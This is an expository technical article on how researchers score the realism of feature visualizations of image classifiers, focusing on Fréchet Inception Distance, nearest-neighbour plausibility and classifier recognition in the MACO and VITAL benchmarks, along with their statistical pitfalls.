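# Realism scores for feature visualizations: Fréchet Inception Distance, nearest-neighbour plausibility and classifier recognition

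## Feature visualizations and why their realism is measured

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that represents what some part of a vision network responds to. Researchers usually start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the chosen part of the network responds strongly. This part, called the unit, can be a single neuron, a channel (one feature detector applied at every position in the image), the output for a class such as "tiger", or a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The network under study is called the target network.

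For most of the history of feature visualization, people judged the images by eye. Since 2023, papers that propose new visualization methods have also reported realism scores, which measure how close the synthetic images are to natural photographs. These scores are needed because of how the images are made.

### Activation maximization

Take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and write $f_u(x)$ for the activation of unit $u$ on image $x$. Activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, looks for

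$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_u(x).$$

The problem is non-convex and has no closed-form solution, so in practice it is solved by gradient ascent. Each step moves the image slightly along the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f_u(x)/\partial x$. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists two settings, the learning rate $\eta$ and a limit on the number of steps. The method works with any network for which this gradient can be computed.

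Feature visualization requires choosing what to maximize. In *Feature Visualization*, whose recipe later papers treat as standard, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) recommend maximizing the class logit (the raw score before the network converts it to a probability) rather than the class probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which reveals little about the class of interest. For a direction $v$ in a layer, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes the alignment of the layer's activations with $v$.

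The procedure fails when run exactly as written. It produces an image full of high-frequency noise, meaning sharp changes from one pixel to the next, which activates the unit very strongly. One reason is that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 free numbers. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and training did little to constrain the network's behaviour elsewhere. Adversarial examples, small pixel changes that flip a classifier's answer, seem to exploit the same weakness. Another reason is that networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions and pooling, and each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient during backpropagation. Olah and colleagues suggest that these patterns are an important part of the explanation but say that they do not fully understand the rest.

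High-frequency patterns are a bigger problem in visualizations of newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the 2017 recipe to a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for training classifiers, and averaged their frequency spectra. The visualizations had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG.

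A feature visualization can reach high activation without looking realistic. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the technique to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in ordinary operation, and the images were a jumble of eyes, paws and fur. Activation is therefore a poor guide to which method makes better images, and comparing methods requires another measure.

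The usual repair subtracts a penalty for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f_u(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

$R(x)$ should be large when $x$ looks unlike a photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Nobody has an $R$ that captures natural images exactly, so papers use approximations. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image at random before each step. Total variation penalizes the edges of real objects too, since they are also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In tests in *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), a low weight on total variation gave noisy images and a high weight gave blurry ones.

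Olah and colleagues place all such repairs on a spectrum of regularization strength. The search produces an adversarial pattern without regularization, while the strongest possible regularization makes it return actual photographs from the dataset, including any misleading correlations they contain.

### The methods whose scores appear in the literature

The methods differ mainly in how much information about real photographs they build in, which matters when realism is measured by closeness to real photographs.

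The simplest baseline optimizes pixel values directly. Fel and colleagues call it CBR and take it from a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. They run it with ten random transformations, so a pattern must still produce high activation when shifted, rotated or rescaled.

Plug-In Inversion also optimizes pixels, but only for class outputs and without a penalty. It grows the image outward from a small central patch over seven stages of increasing resolution, and randomly alters the brightness and contrast of each colour channel throughout. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that these colour shifts force the optimization to find meaningful shapes, because realistic colour is no longer enough to produce a high class score.

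The Fourier method of Olah and colleagues writes the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$, where $z$ holds the frequency coefficients to optimize, $w$ boosts the low frequencies and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform. It also removes the correlations between colours, as measured on the training set. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them, but only slowly.

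MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), the method of Fel and colleagues, goes further by splitting each coefficient into a magnitude $r$ and a phase $\varphi$, holding $r$ at its average over natural images and optimizing only $\varphi$. This halves the number of free parameters and removes $\lambda$. The method is motivated by psychophysical evidence that people recognize objects mostly by phase. The constraint does not ensure realism, because a natural magnitude spectrum combined with random phases gives a cloudy texture that does not look like a photograph.

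*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepInversion, a method for recovering training-like images from a classifier. It uses the mean and variance of each channel over the training data, which many networks already store in their batch normalization layers. DeepInversion optimizes a batch of images for their class scores and, in addition to the usual pixel penalties, penalizes any gap between the batch's channel statistics and the stored ones. Standard ViTs have no batch normalization layers, so the method does not apply to them.

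*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing an activation. For a class, it takes 50 random training images, sorts the activation values within each channel, averages the sorted lists, and adjusts a synthetic image until its own sorted values match the averages. This discourages repeating a pattern across the whole image, because the repetition would put too many high values in a channel. For an inner neuron, the reference images are the patches that activate it most, and VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to that neuron.

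Learned priors restrict the search to images that a generative model, such as a GAN or a diffusion model, is likely to produce. They give the most photographic results, but make it hard to tell what came from the target network and what came from the generator. Fel and colleagues excluded them from their comparison because the prior would improve the scores by itself. The comparison in *VITAL* doesn't include them either.

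### Realism, recognizability and faithfulness

People want several qualities in a feature visualization, and these are easy to confuse. Realism is how close the image is to natural images, as measured by a score or judged by a person. Recognizability is whether a viewer or another classifier can identify what the image shows. Faithfulness is how well the image shows what activates the unit on the inputs of interest.

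A recognizable visualization can mislead viewers about what a unit detects, as with unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Simple optimization of this unit produces something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward-curving edges, so viewers would naturally conclude that the unit detects dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then added a term to the objective that rewards differences among several visualizations of the same unit. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that excite the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

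If the first visualization were improved until it passed for a photograph of a dog, its realism would go up, but the viewer would be more firmly convinced of the wrong hypothesis. The spoon image is a photograph, so no synthetic image can be more realistic, and anyone can name what it shows, yet on its own it would suggest that the unit detects spoons. A bare patch of fur texture would look odd as a photograph and would probably be hard for a classifier to recognize, but it would describe the unit better than the dog or the spoon.

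The problem partly remains even for class outputs, where the right answer seems to be "a picture of the class". Görgün and colleagues visualized ResNet50's output for "agaric", a type of mushroom, with and without their relevance weighting. With the weighting, the image showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, and they conclude that the network classifies by these features. The unweighted image is easier for a person to read. They call this a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. Their interpretation assumes that the relevance estimates are correct.

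The more realistic visualization is also not always the more recognizable one. In the comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues, DeepInversion produced natural colours and textures, but some of its images did not clearly show the intended class. Plug-In Inversion produced clearer objects with strange colours.

The best reason to measure realism is that a visualization seems to need some closeness to natural images to be useful, since a noise pattern that never occurs in practice is weak evidence of how the unit behaves in practice. Realism is also convenient to measure. There is no direct measure of faithfulness, studies with people are slow and costly, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski wrote as late as 2026 that there is "no accepted metric for human interpretability". Neither reason shows that realism is enough to make a visualization useful, and Fel and colleagues, who did most to establish the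 scores, warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network effectively.

### From images to a number

All the scores start by feeding a set of visualizations to a reference network, whose features or predictions supply the measurement. This may or may not be the target network. Scores based on features also pass a reference set of natural images through the same network and represent each image, synthetic or natural, by its embedding, the vector of activations at one chosen layer. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the two sets of embeddings as wholes, while nearest-neighbour scores measure how far each visualization lies from the closest natural images. Recognition scores count how often the reference network's prediction matches the intended class, and use natural photographs only to show what a good result would be.

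An FID score depends on the network, layer, images and sample size used to compute it. For example, *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) computes FID from 2,048 features of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. It pools 2,000 optimized images per method and compares them with 1,000 natural images, each counted twice. To measure how much of the original image survives the optimization, it uses cosine similarity and a different network, ResNet18.

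Most published realism scores for feature visualizations come from two benchmarks, one in the MACO paper (NeurIPS 2023) and one in the VITAL paper (ICCV 2025).

| | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target networks | FlexiViT, ViT, ResNetV2 | ResNet50, ConvNeXt-base, DenseNet121, ViT-L-16, ViT-L-32 |
| Visualizations | 500, each for the logit of one ImageNet class | Three random seeds for every ImageNet class |
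| Methods | MACO, Fourier, CBR | VITAL, MACO, Fourier, DeepInversion, Plug-In Inversion |
| Distance scores | FID with Inception-v3; plausibility score (distance to the nearest natural images of the class) | FID with ResNet50 and with the target network |
| Recognition scores | Six other ImageNet classifiers | The target network itself; CLIP, a model that matches images with text |

All the scores in the table are for visualizations of class outputs. A class comes with labelled photographs to compare against, but for an inner neuron someone would first have to decide which photographs count as its natural counterparts. Görgün and colleagues also test visualizations of 90 inner neurons, using two other measures that compare how strongly a neuron responds to its visualizations with how strongly it responds to the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate it most. The VITAL benchmark uses three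 seeds for each of 1,000 classes, which gives 3,000 images per method and network. The MACO paper is unclear about whether its 500 images are the count for each network or for all three together.

Fel and colleagues call their scores the first attempt at a systematic evaluation of feature visualization methods. This claim is fair for the combination of scores but less so for the individual ones. Yin and colleagues had already tested DeepInversion's images on four other ImageNet networks and computed their Inception Score, an older measure that is higher when Inception-v3 classifies the images confidently and into many different classes. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated both kinds of test on one image per class from a ViT and a ResMLP (a network built from plain fully connected layers). Both papers were about inverting classifiers, and neither measured the distance from the visualizations to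 a set of photographs.

The two benchmarks also set up the Fourier baseline differently. In the MACO paper, Fourier uses ten transformations from Lucid, the code library of the 2017 article, while MACO uses only two, random crops and added noise. Görgün and colleagues run Fourier with MACO's settings and change only how the image is initialized. They generate images at 224 and 1,024 pixels a side, whereas the MACO paper uses 512 and crops the centre for FID. Fourier and MACO scores are therefore not comparable between the two papers, even where the metric has the same name.

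## Choosing the natural images and the baselines

Every realism score measures how far visualizations lie from a particular set of photographs. Suppose a visualization of a network's "tiger" output looks exactly like a photograph of a spaniel. It counts as realistic if the reference set is all of ImageNet, which contains many spaniels, but not if the set contains only tigers.

### Which photographs to compare with

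A score that uses all of ImageNet as its reference set tests whether an image resembles photographs in general. Restricting the set to the visualized class also tests whether the image shows that class. The plausibility score of Fel and colleagues uses photographs of the visualized class, and both benchmark papers describe their FID as a comparison with natural images of the same object category.

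This description is probably not literally true of FID. FID fits a Gaussian to each set of embeddings, and the MACO benchmark seems to have only one visualization per class, which gives no information about spread. The VITAL benchmark has three. Presumably both papers pool all classes and compute a single distance. If so, swapping the labels of the tiger and spaniel visualizations would not change the FID, because the pooled set would contain the same images. The swap would change a nearest-neighbour score computed class by class.

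Another option is to keep only the photographs that the target network classifies correctly, as Görgün and colleagues do in their CLIP test. This makes some sense, since a photograph that the network gets wrong is a poor example of what it associates with the class. But the filter also affects the result. CLIP recognizes between 64.78% and 70.64% of the photographs, depending on the target network, even though CLIP itself stays the same. The filter probably also removes cluttered and unusual photographs, which leaves a set that is easier and more uniform than the class as a whole.

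Changing the dataset can greatly change the scale of the scores. In a test by Görgün and colleagues with a ResNet50, VITAL gets an FID of 58.79 on ImageNet and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The Fourier method gets 34.87 on CIFAR-10, which is nominally better than VITAL's ImageNet score, even though CLIP recognizes only 11.4% of those Fourier images, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

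### What could replace the class for an inner unit

The scores of Fel and colleagues apply only to class outputs, partly because inner units lack labelled photographs. The transferability score also needs other classifiers with the same output. MobileNet and a ViT both have an output for "tiger", but nobody can say in advance which channel of MobileNet, if any, corresponds to a given channel of the ViT.

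The obvious replacement is a set of images that strongly activate the unit. VITAL builds such a set to make its visualizations of inner neurons. It cuts the training images into patches, averages the neuron's activation over each patch, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring patches, taking at most one from each photograph. The same procedure could supply a reference set for scoring. Patches seem better suited to this than whole photographs, because most photographs also show things unrelated to the unit.

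However, some units respond to several unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues show a ResNet50 channel that responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a family of songbirds). The average embedding of burritos and dogs may not correspond to any real image, which makes it a strange target for a realism score. For such channels, the researchers group 1,000 patches into clusters and visualize each cluster separately. A realism score could also treat each cluster separately. *Structured Visual Landscape* describes a similar problem with regions of the human brain, where the photographs that produce strong responses are scattered across CLIP's embedding space.

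Patches are also a problem for FID. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) computes FID between generated textures and 10,000 crops of a photographed texture. The scores were much worse than the best values on common datasets such as ImageNet. According to the paper, FID values from different datasets are not directly comparable, and the score depends on a network trained to recognize ImageNet's object categories. These caveats matter for patches because a patch of fur has more in common with these textures than with a photograph of a whole dog.

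Finally, a reference set chosen by activation differs from unit to unit. It works for comparing two visualization methods on the same unit, but comparisons between units or networks would be hard to interpret.

### Resolution and cropping

For FID, Fel and colleagues crop their 512-pixel images to the central 299 by 299 pixels, which they say avoids a bias towards the centre. The crop discards about two thirds of each image, so anything near the edges has no effect on the score.

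Görgün and colleagues ran MACO and Fourier at two resolutions on three convolutional networks. In the table, FID uses ResNet50 features, and accuracy is the share of visualizations that the target network assigns to the intended class.

| Target network | Method | FID at 224 pixels | FID at 1,024 pixels | Accuracy at 224 | Accuracy at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 360.74 | 494.57 | 29.43% | 2.10% |
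| ResNet50 | Fourier | 422.44 | 430.58 | 21.30% | 3.43% |
| ConvNeXt-base | MACO | 369.64 | 495.69 | 66.07% | 21.07% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Fourier | 453.91 | 529.33 | 60.07% | 14.27% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 418.60 | 475.39 | 9.20% | 1.60% |
| DenseNet121 | Fourier | 409.89 | 437.18 | 15.53% | 1.80% |

The higher resolution gave a worse FID in all six cases. It also reversed the ranking on ResNet50, where MACO's FID is about 62 points better than Fourier's at 224 pixels but about 64 points worse at 1,024. Görgün and colleagues still found the larger MACO images easier to read, though they treat this as a subjective impression that the scores did not confirm.

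The accuracy figures suggest another explanation. These methods optimize each image to raise its class score in the target network, yet ResNet50 recognizes only 2% of the larger MACO images. During optimization, the network sees random crops that cover about a quarter of the image. If the researchers then shrank the whole image for scoring, as is usual, much of the detail in those crops may have been lost or distorted, though a person looking at the full-size image would still see that detail. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a real difference in realism.

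### Resizing, compression and transparency

The way software shrinks an image also affects FID. Software should blur an image before shrinking it, and use more blur for greater reductions, to prevent fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns, called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the standard FID code for PyTorch and TensorFlow did not adjust the blur to the amount of shrinking. They shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different methods and measured the FID between the results, which would be zero if the choice of method made no difference. Two methods that adjust the blur differed by 0.64. The PyTorch and TensorFlow methods each differed from the recommended one by about 4.3, and shrinking without any blur gave 7.43.

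Compression had a larger effect. Face photographs of 256 pixels saved as JPEG files at a common quality setting had an FID of about 21 from the uncompressed originals, although people can hardly see the difference. A strong image generator of the time scored about 3 on the same dataset. Parmar and colleagues also trained a generator on JPEG photographs of churches, and lightly compressing its output improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

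Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on feature visualizations. Most gaps between visualization methods are much larger than 4 points, but some are not. In the benchmark of Fel and colleagues, MACO beats Fourier by only 5.5 points on ResNetV2. The effect could be larger for visualizations than for faces, because many visualizations have more of the fine detail that causes aliasing. Görgün and colleagues cite the PyTorch code that Parmar and colleagues criticized, and its resizing would matter most for their 1,024-pixel images. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, so a visualization that has never been compressed may also differ from them for reasons unrelated to the target network.

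MACO adds a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that received little gradient during optimization. Classifiers take no transparency channel, so the faded parts must be filled with a background colour before scoring, and that colour affects the embedding. When Fel and colleagues removed the mask on FlexiViT, FID improved slightly, from 211.0 to 208.1, but the plausibility score worsened from 571.68 to 617.9. They conclude that the mask has no significant effect on any score. That seems right for FID but too strong for plausibility, where the change is almost half of MACO's lead over Fourier in the same test.

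The main benchmark in the same paper gives MACO an FID of 230.68 on FlexiViT instead of 211.0, and the paper does not explain why. The difference is as large as MACO's lead over Fourier on FlexiViT in that benchmark, so readers should compare scores only within a single table.

### Overlap with the images used for optimization

A method could get an excellent realism score by copying photographs from the reference set. Milder forms of this problem, known as leakage, arise when a method uses some of the photographs it is later scored against.

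MACO and DeepInversion use only averages over many photographs. VITAL depends much more on individual images because it matches each class visualization to 50 training photographs of that class. Neither the VITAL paper nor its supplement states which photographs, or how many, form the FID reference set, so the set may include the 50 used for matching.

An experiment by Görgün and colleagues limits how much any overlap could matter. They also ran VITAL with 50 photographs from the test set instead of training images, and its FID rose from 58.79 to 65.93. If the FID reference set comes entirely from the training images or entirely from the test images, one of these two runs had no overlap with it, so VITAL scores 65.93 or better without overlap. MACO's best score on the same network is 360.74, so copying does not explain VITAL's lead over it. VITAL also has a separate advantage because it optimizes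 the kind of features that the score measures.

The number of photographs that VITAL imitates matters more. With 5 per class instead of 50, its FID improved to 40.30, but the share of images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.62% to 57.60%. Tuning this number by FID alone would therefore lead to the setting with the worst recognition. The two scores probably disagree because an average over few photographs keeps more of their individual peculiarities, which brings the visualizations closer to real photographs as a set but makes them less typical of the class.

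The overlap could be more direct in *Structured Visual Landscape*. Its method, Vis-Lens, starts from a photograph and shifts the photograph's embedding towards higher or lower activation. A diffusion model then generates a new image from the shifted embedding. If the FID reference set includes the starting photographs, an edit that changed almost nothing would tend to score well. Vis-Lens's FID ranges from 137 to 178 across seven brain regions, compared with 189 to 256 for the rival method BrainACTIV. Both methods start from photographs, so if the sets overlapped, the scores would partly reflect how much each method changes its starting photographs.

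Counterfactual explanations edit an image until a classifier changes its answer. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) notes that comparing edited images with their own originals makes them look more realistic than they are, since most pixels stay the same. Its alternative, sFID, splits the images into groups and compares edited images from one group with originals from another. For VITAL, optimizing towards training photographs and computing FID against validation photographs would be enough to avoid the same problem.

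### Baselines

An FID of 231 is hard to interpret by itself. Three baselines would help, each scored the same way as the visualizations.

Held-out photographs of the same classes provide the natural baseline, which is the score of images known to be realistic. The FID baseline would not be zero, because two finite samples of photographs always differ somewhat. The number of held-out photographs should match the number of visualizations, because sample size affects FID.

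Scoring photographs of another class as a baseline shows how much the score depends on content. If photographs of mushrooms score almost as well as photographs of tigers against a reference set of tigers, the score mostly measures whether something looks like a photograph. For a pooled FID, the baseline photographs would have to come from classes outside the reference set, because a pooled FID doesn't use class labels and shuffling them wouldn't change the score.

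A noise baseline gives the score of an image with no information about the class. Plain pixel noise is easy to beat. For MACO, a harder baseline would be images with the same natural frequency magnitudes but random phases. MACO's advantage over these images would show what the optimization adds beyond the spectrum that the method imposes from the start.

The published comparisons report almost none of these baselines. The score tables of Fel and colleagues give no scores for photographs, wrong-class images or noise. MACO's FID of 230.68 on FlexiViT is better than Fourier's 250.25, but without the baselines we can't tell whether MACO's images are much closer to photographs or whether both sets are close to noise and differ only slightly. *Structured Visual Landscape* also has no natural-image baseline for its FID scores.

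Görgün and colleagues report only CLIP results for natural ImageNet photographs, not FID, and they report no wrong-class or noise baseline. Their closest experiment to a wrong-class baseline mixes photographs from other classes into the set that VITAL imitates. With 5, 10 and 20 such photographs, FID rose from 58.79 to 72.73, 86.73 and 113.30, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.30%. The target network still recognized over 99.8% of the images. FID therefore responds to the wrong content in this case, but the experiment changes how the visualizations are made, so it does not show what real photographs of another class would score.

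On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognizes 68.17% of VITAL's visualizations but only 64.78% of the photographs, the one natural baseline that Görgün and colleagues report. The visualizations are visibly less realistic than photographs, and the paper compares some of them to paintings by Manet. They may be easier to recognize because each one is built from what 50 photographs have in common, while a single photograph can show its subject half hidden or in an unusual setting.

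## Fréchet Inception Distance on a set of visualizations

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to measure how well a GAN imitates its training photographs. A good generator should match both the look and variety of the photographs, so FID compares two sets of images and doesn't score individual images. Feature visualizations have a different purpose, which causes several problems when researchers apply FID to them.

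### Computing the score

To compute FID, feed every visualization to Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer. The average of these embeddings is the mean vector $\mu_v$. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ has 2,048 rows and columns and holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of every pair of features. The reference set gives $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ in the same way. The score is then

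$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_v - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_v\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right),$$

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the exponent ½ stands for a matrix square root.

Heusel and colleagues start from the fact that two distributions are the same if enough functions of the data have the same average under both. For practical reasons, they keep only the mean and covariance. They treat the embeddings as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

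The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. If we picture each Gaussian as a pile of sand, FID is the smallest average squared distance that the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) splits this average into two parts. One comes from moving every grain by the same amount to close the gap between the means, and the other comes from stretching or shrinking the pile around its centre. The formula has two terms because these two parts add up to the total.

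Because FID is a squared distance, an FID of 231 corresponds to a distance of about 15, and halving that distance would divide the score by four.

### What the two terms respond to

The mean term is the squared distance between the average embeddings. It grows when the visualizations have, on average, too much or too little of some feature, such as one that responds to fine texture. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a set in which half the images are too smooth and half too rough can have a mean term near zero.

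*Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the covariance term is the squared Bures distance, a standard distance between covariance matrices. The term is zero only if the two matrices are equal. It grows when the visualizations vary too little or too much, and when features that occur together in photographs do not occur together in the visualizations.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

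$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_v - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_v - \sigma_r)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature measures fine texture and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over natural photographs. Three very different sets of visualizations then get the same score:

| Set of visualizations | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Covariance term | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
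| Normal texture, almost no variety | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Too much texture, normal variety | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Normal texture on average, too much variety | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

FID therefore cannot distinguish a loss of variety from a shift in content. Someone choosing a visualization method would probably care much more about the shift. Reporting the two terms separately would solve this problem, and the software already computes both, but Fel and colleagues report only the sum.

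Two sets can differ even when the FID between them is zero. If half the visualizations had a texture value of −1 and half had +1, their mean would be 0 and their standard deviation 1, so their FID from the photographs would be zero. Yet about two thirds of a Gaussian with these parameters lies between −1 and 1, where there would be no visualizations. *FLD+* (2024) makes the same point with a mixture of four Gaussians, which has an FID of 0 from a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance.

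Real Inception embeddings are not Gaussian either. Bińkowski and colleagues note in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) that their values are never negative and that about 2% are exactly zero. The formula still compares means and covariances correctly, but it doesn't measure how far one actual set of embeddings would have to move to match the other.

### One prototype per class

A visualization of a class output is a kind of prototype, a single image that represents the whole class. FID penalizes prototypes for lacking variety, and the size of the penalty depends on whether researchers score each class separately or pool all classes.

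Suppose they score each class separately with one visualization $x$. The usual covariance formula divides by the number of images minus one, so it has no answer for a single image. Setting the covariance to zero gives

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|x - \mu_c\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe the photographs of the class. This is the average squared distance from the visualization to those photographs. An image exactly at the class average still scores $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$, the total variance of the class, and no single image can do better. A randomly chosen photograph of the class would score twice as much on average, because its own expected squared distance from the class average is also $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$. Scored this way, an average-looking image beats most real photographs.

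Pooling all classes, as both benchmarks probably do, reduces the penalty but does not remove it. The pooled photographs vary both between class averages and within each class, while a set with one prototype per class should vary only between classes. Suppose a feature has a total variance of 1, with 0.25 between classes and 0.75 within them. Prototypes that lie exactly at their class averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their pooled FID is $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. Each prototype would get 0.75 if the classes were scored separately.

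If we add random variation to these perfect prototypes, for example in their backgrounds or overall colour, until their standard deviation reaches 1, the pooled FID falls from 0.25 to 0, even though the typical image is now further from its class average. A visualization method could improve its FID by accident in this way, and a method that removed distracting variation could make its FID worse.

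The penalty makes sense for generators. Heusel and colleagues were concerned with mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image, and a score for generators should detect this. But nobody expects one visualization of the "tiger" output to show every pose and background in which tigers appear. Several different visualizations of a unit can be useful, as they were for the fur-texture unit in GoogLeNet, but they should show the variety in what activates the unit, which may have little to do with the variety of the photographs in a class.

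The methods in a benchmark all produce the same number of prototypes, but the penalty cancels out in a comparison between them only if their visualizations also have the same covariance. There is no reason to assume that they do.

### Small sets

FID also depends strongly on the number of images. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each score, whereas the MACO benchmark uses 500 visualizations.

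A covariance matrix computed from 500 images has rank at most 499, because subtracting the mean uses up one degree of freedom. The embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so the fitted Gaussian has zero variance in at least 1,549 directions. Natural photographs vary in these directions, and this difference increases the covariance term of the FID. If natural embeddings had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, this alone would add at least 1,549 points to the FID of any set of 500 images, including real photographs. The actual effect is smaller, since natural embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, but it can't be zero unless natural embeddings also vary in at most 499 directions.

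The problem comes from the number of dimensions. Bińkowski and colleagues derived the exact expected FID for one-dimensional Gaussians. By their formula, 500 samples have an expected FID of only 0.003 from the distribution they were drawn from. With 2,048 dimensions, they compared CIFAR-10's training and test photographs, whose FID should be close to zero. The estimate from 10,000 images was about 8.1 and was still falling as they added images.

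FID is therefore biased upward in small samples. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions. They consider a mixture of two distributions, with weight $\alpha$ on one of them. The expected value of any estimator that uses $n$ images is a polynomial in $\alpha$. The true FID contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in $\alpha$ and generally not a polynomial, so the estimator's expected value cannot equal the true FID for every $\alpha$.

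A constant bias would not affect comparisons between methods, but the bias also depends on the images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, computed FID for several generators at different sample sizes $N$ and found that

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

with a very different $K$ for each generator. Two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, changed places in the ranking as $N$ changed. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a more extreme case from artificial embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. Two distributions had true FIDs of 1,123.0 and 1,114.8 from a third. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples, it was right every time.

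Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that all comparisons at a fixed sample size are unreliable seems too strong for similar generators with many images. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), reducing the sample from 50,000 to 25,000 images raised FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and left the ranking unchanged. But those sets were at least fifty times larger than the MACO benchmark's, and the images came from related samplers. Visualizations optimized in pixel space and visualizations with a fixed frequency spectrum have less in common, so the biases in their FID scores could differ more.

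Chong and Forsyth also propose correcting the bias by computing FID at several sample sizes, fitting a straight line against $1/N$, and taking its value at $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to an infinite number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) treats this as the simplest of a family of corrections and develops versions that cancel more terms of the bias.

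Extrapolation is hard to use with 500 visualizations. In *ArtFID* (2022), which scores images whose artistic style has been changed, the smallest subset in the fit has 5,000 images. The derivation of a $1/N$ bias in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) assumes more images than dimensions. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tests extrapolation below that limit, from 150 images, using a version of FID for medical images that also has 2,048 features. The correction closed only 36% of the gap to the score from a larger sample, because the bias near the actual sample size changed about three times as fast as the fitted line.

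Using only the mean term would avoid most of these difficulties. *MIND* (2026) finds that the mean term needs far fewer samples than full FID, probably because it requires estimating 2,048 averages instead of a whole covariance matrix. Dropping the covariance term would also stop penalizing prototypes for lack of variety. However, the same paper finds the mean term even less robust than FID, and errors in opposite directions would still cancel.

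### KID and CMMD

Two alternatives to FID replace the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. If two sets come from the same distribution, images from different sets should be as similar on average as images from the same set. Writing $x, x'$ for two visualizations and $y, y'$ for two natural images,

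$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Averaging $k$ over all pairs of images, except pairs of an image with itself, gives an unbiased estimate of this quantity at any sample size, including 500.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, keeps the Inception-v3 embeddings and uses the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x^\top y}{2048} + 1\right)^3.$$

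The cubic power makes KID sensitive to skewness as well as to means and covariances. In the CIFAR-10 test, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still large.

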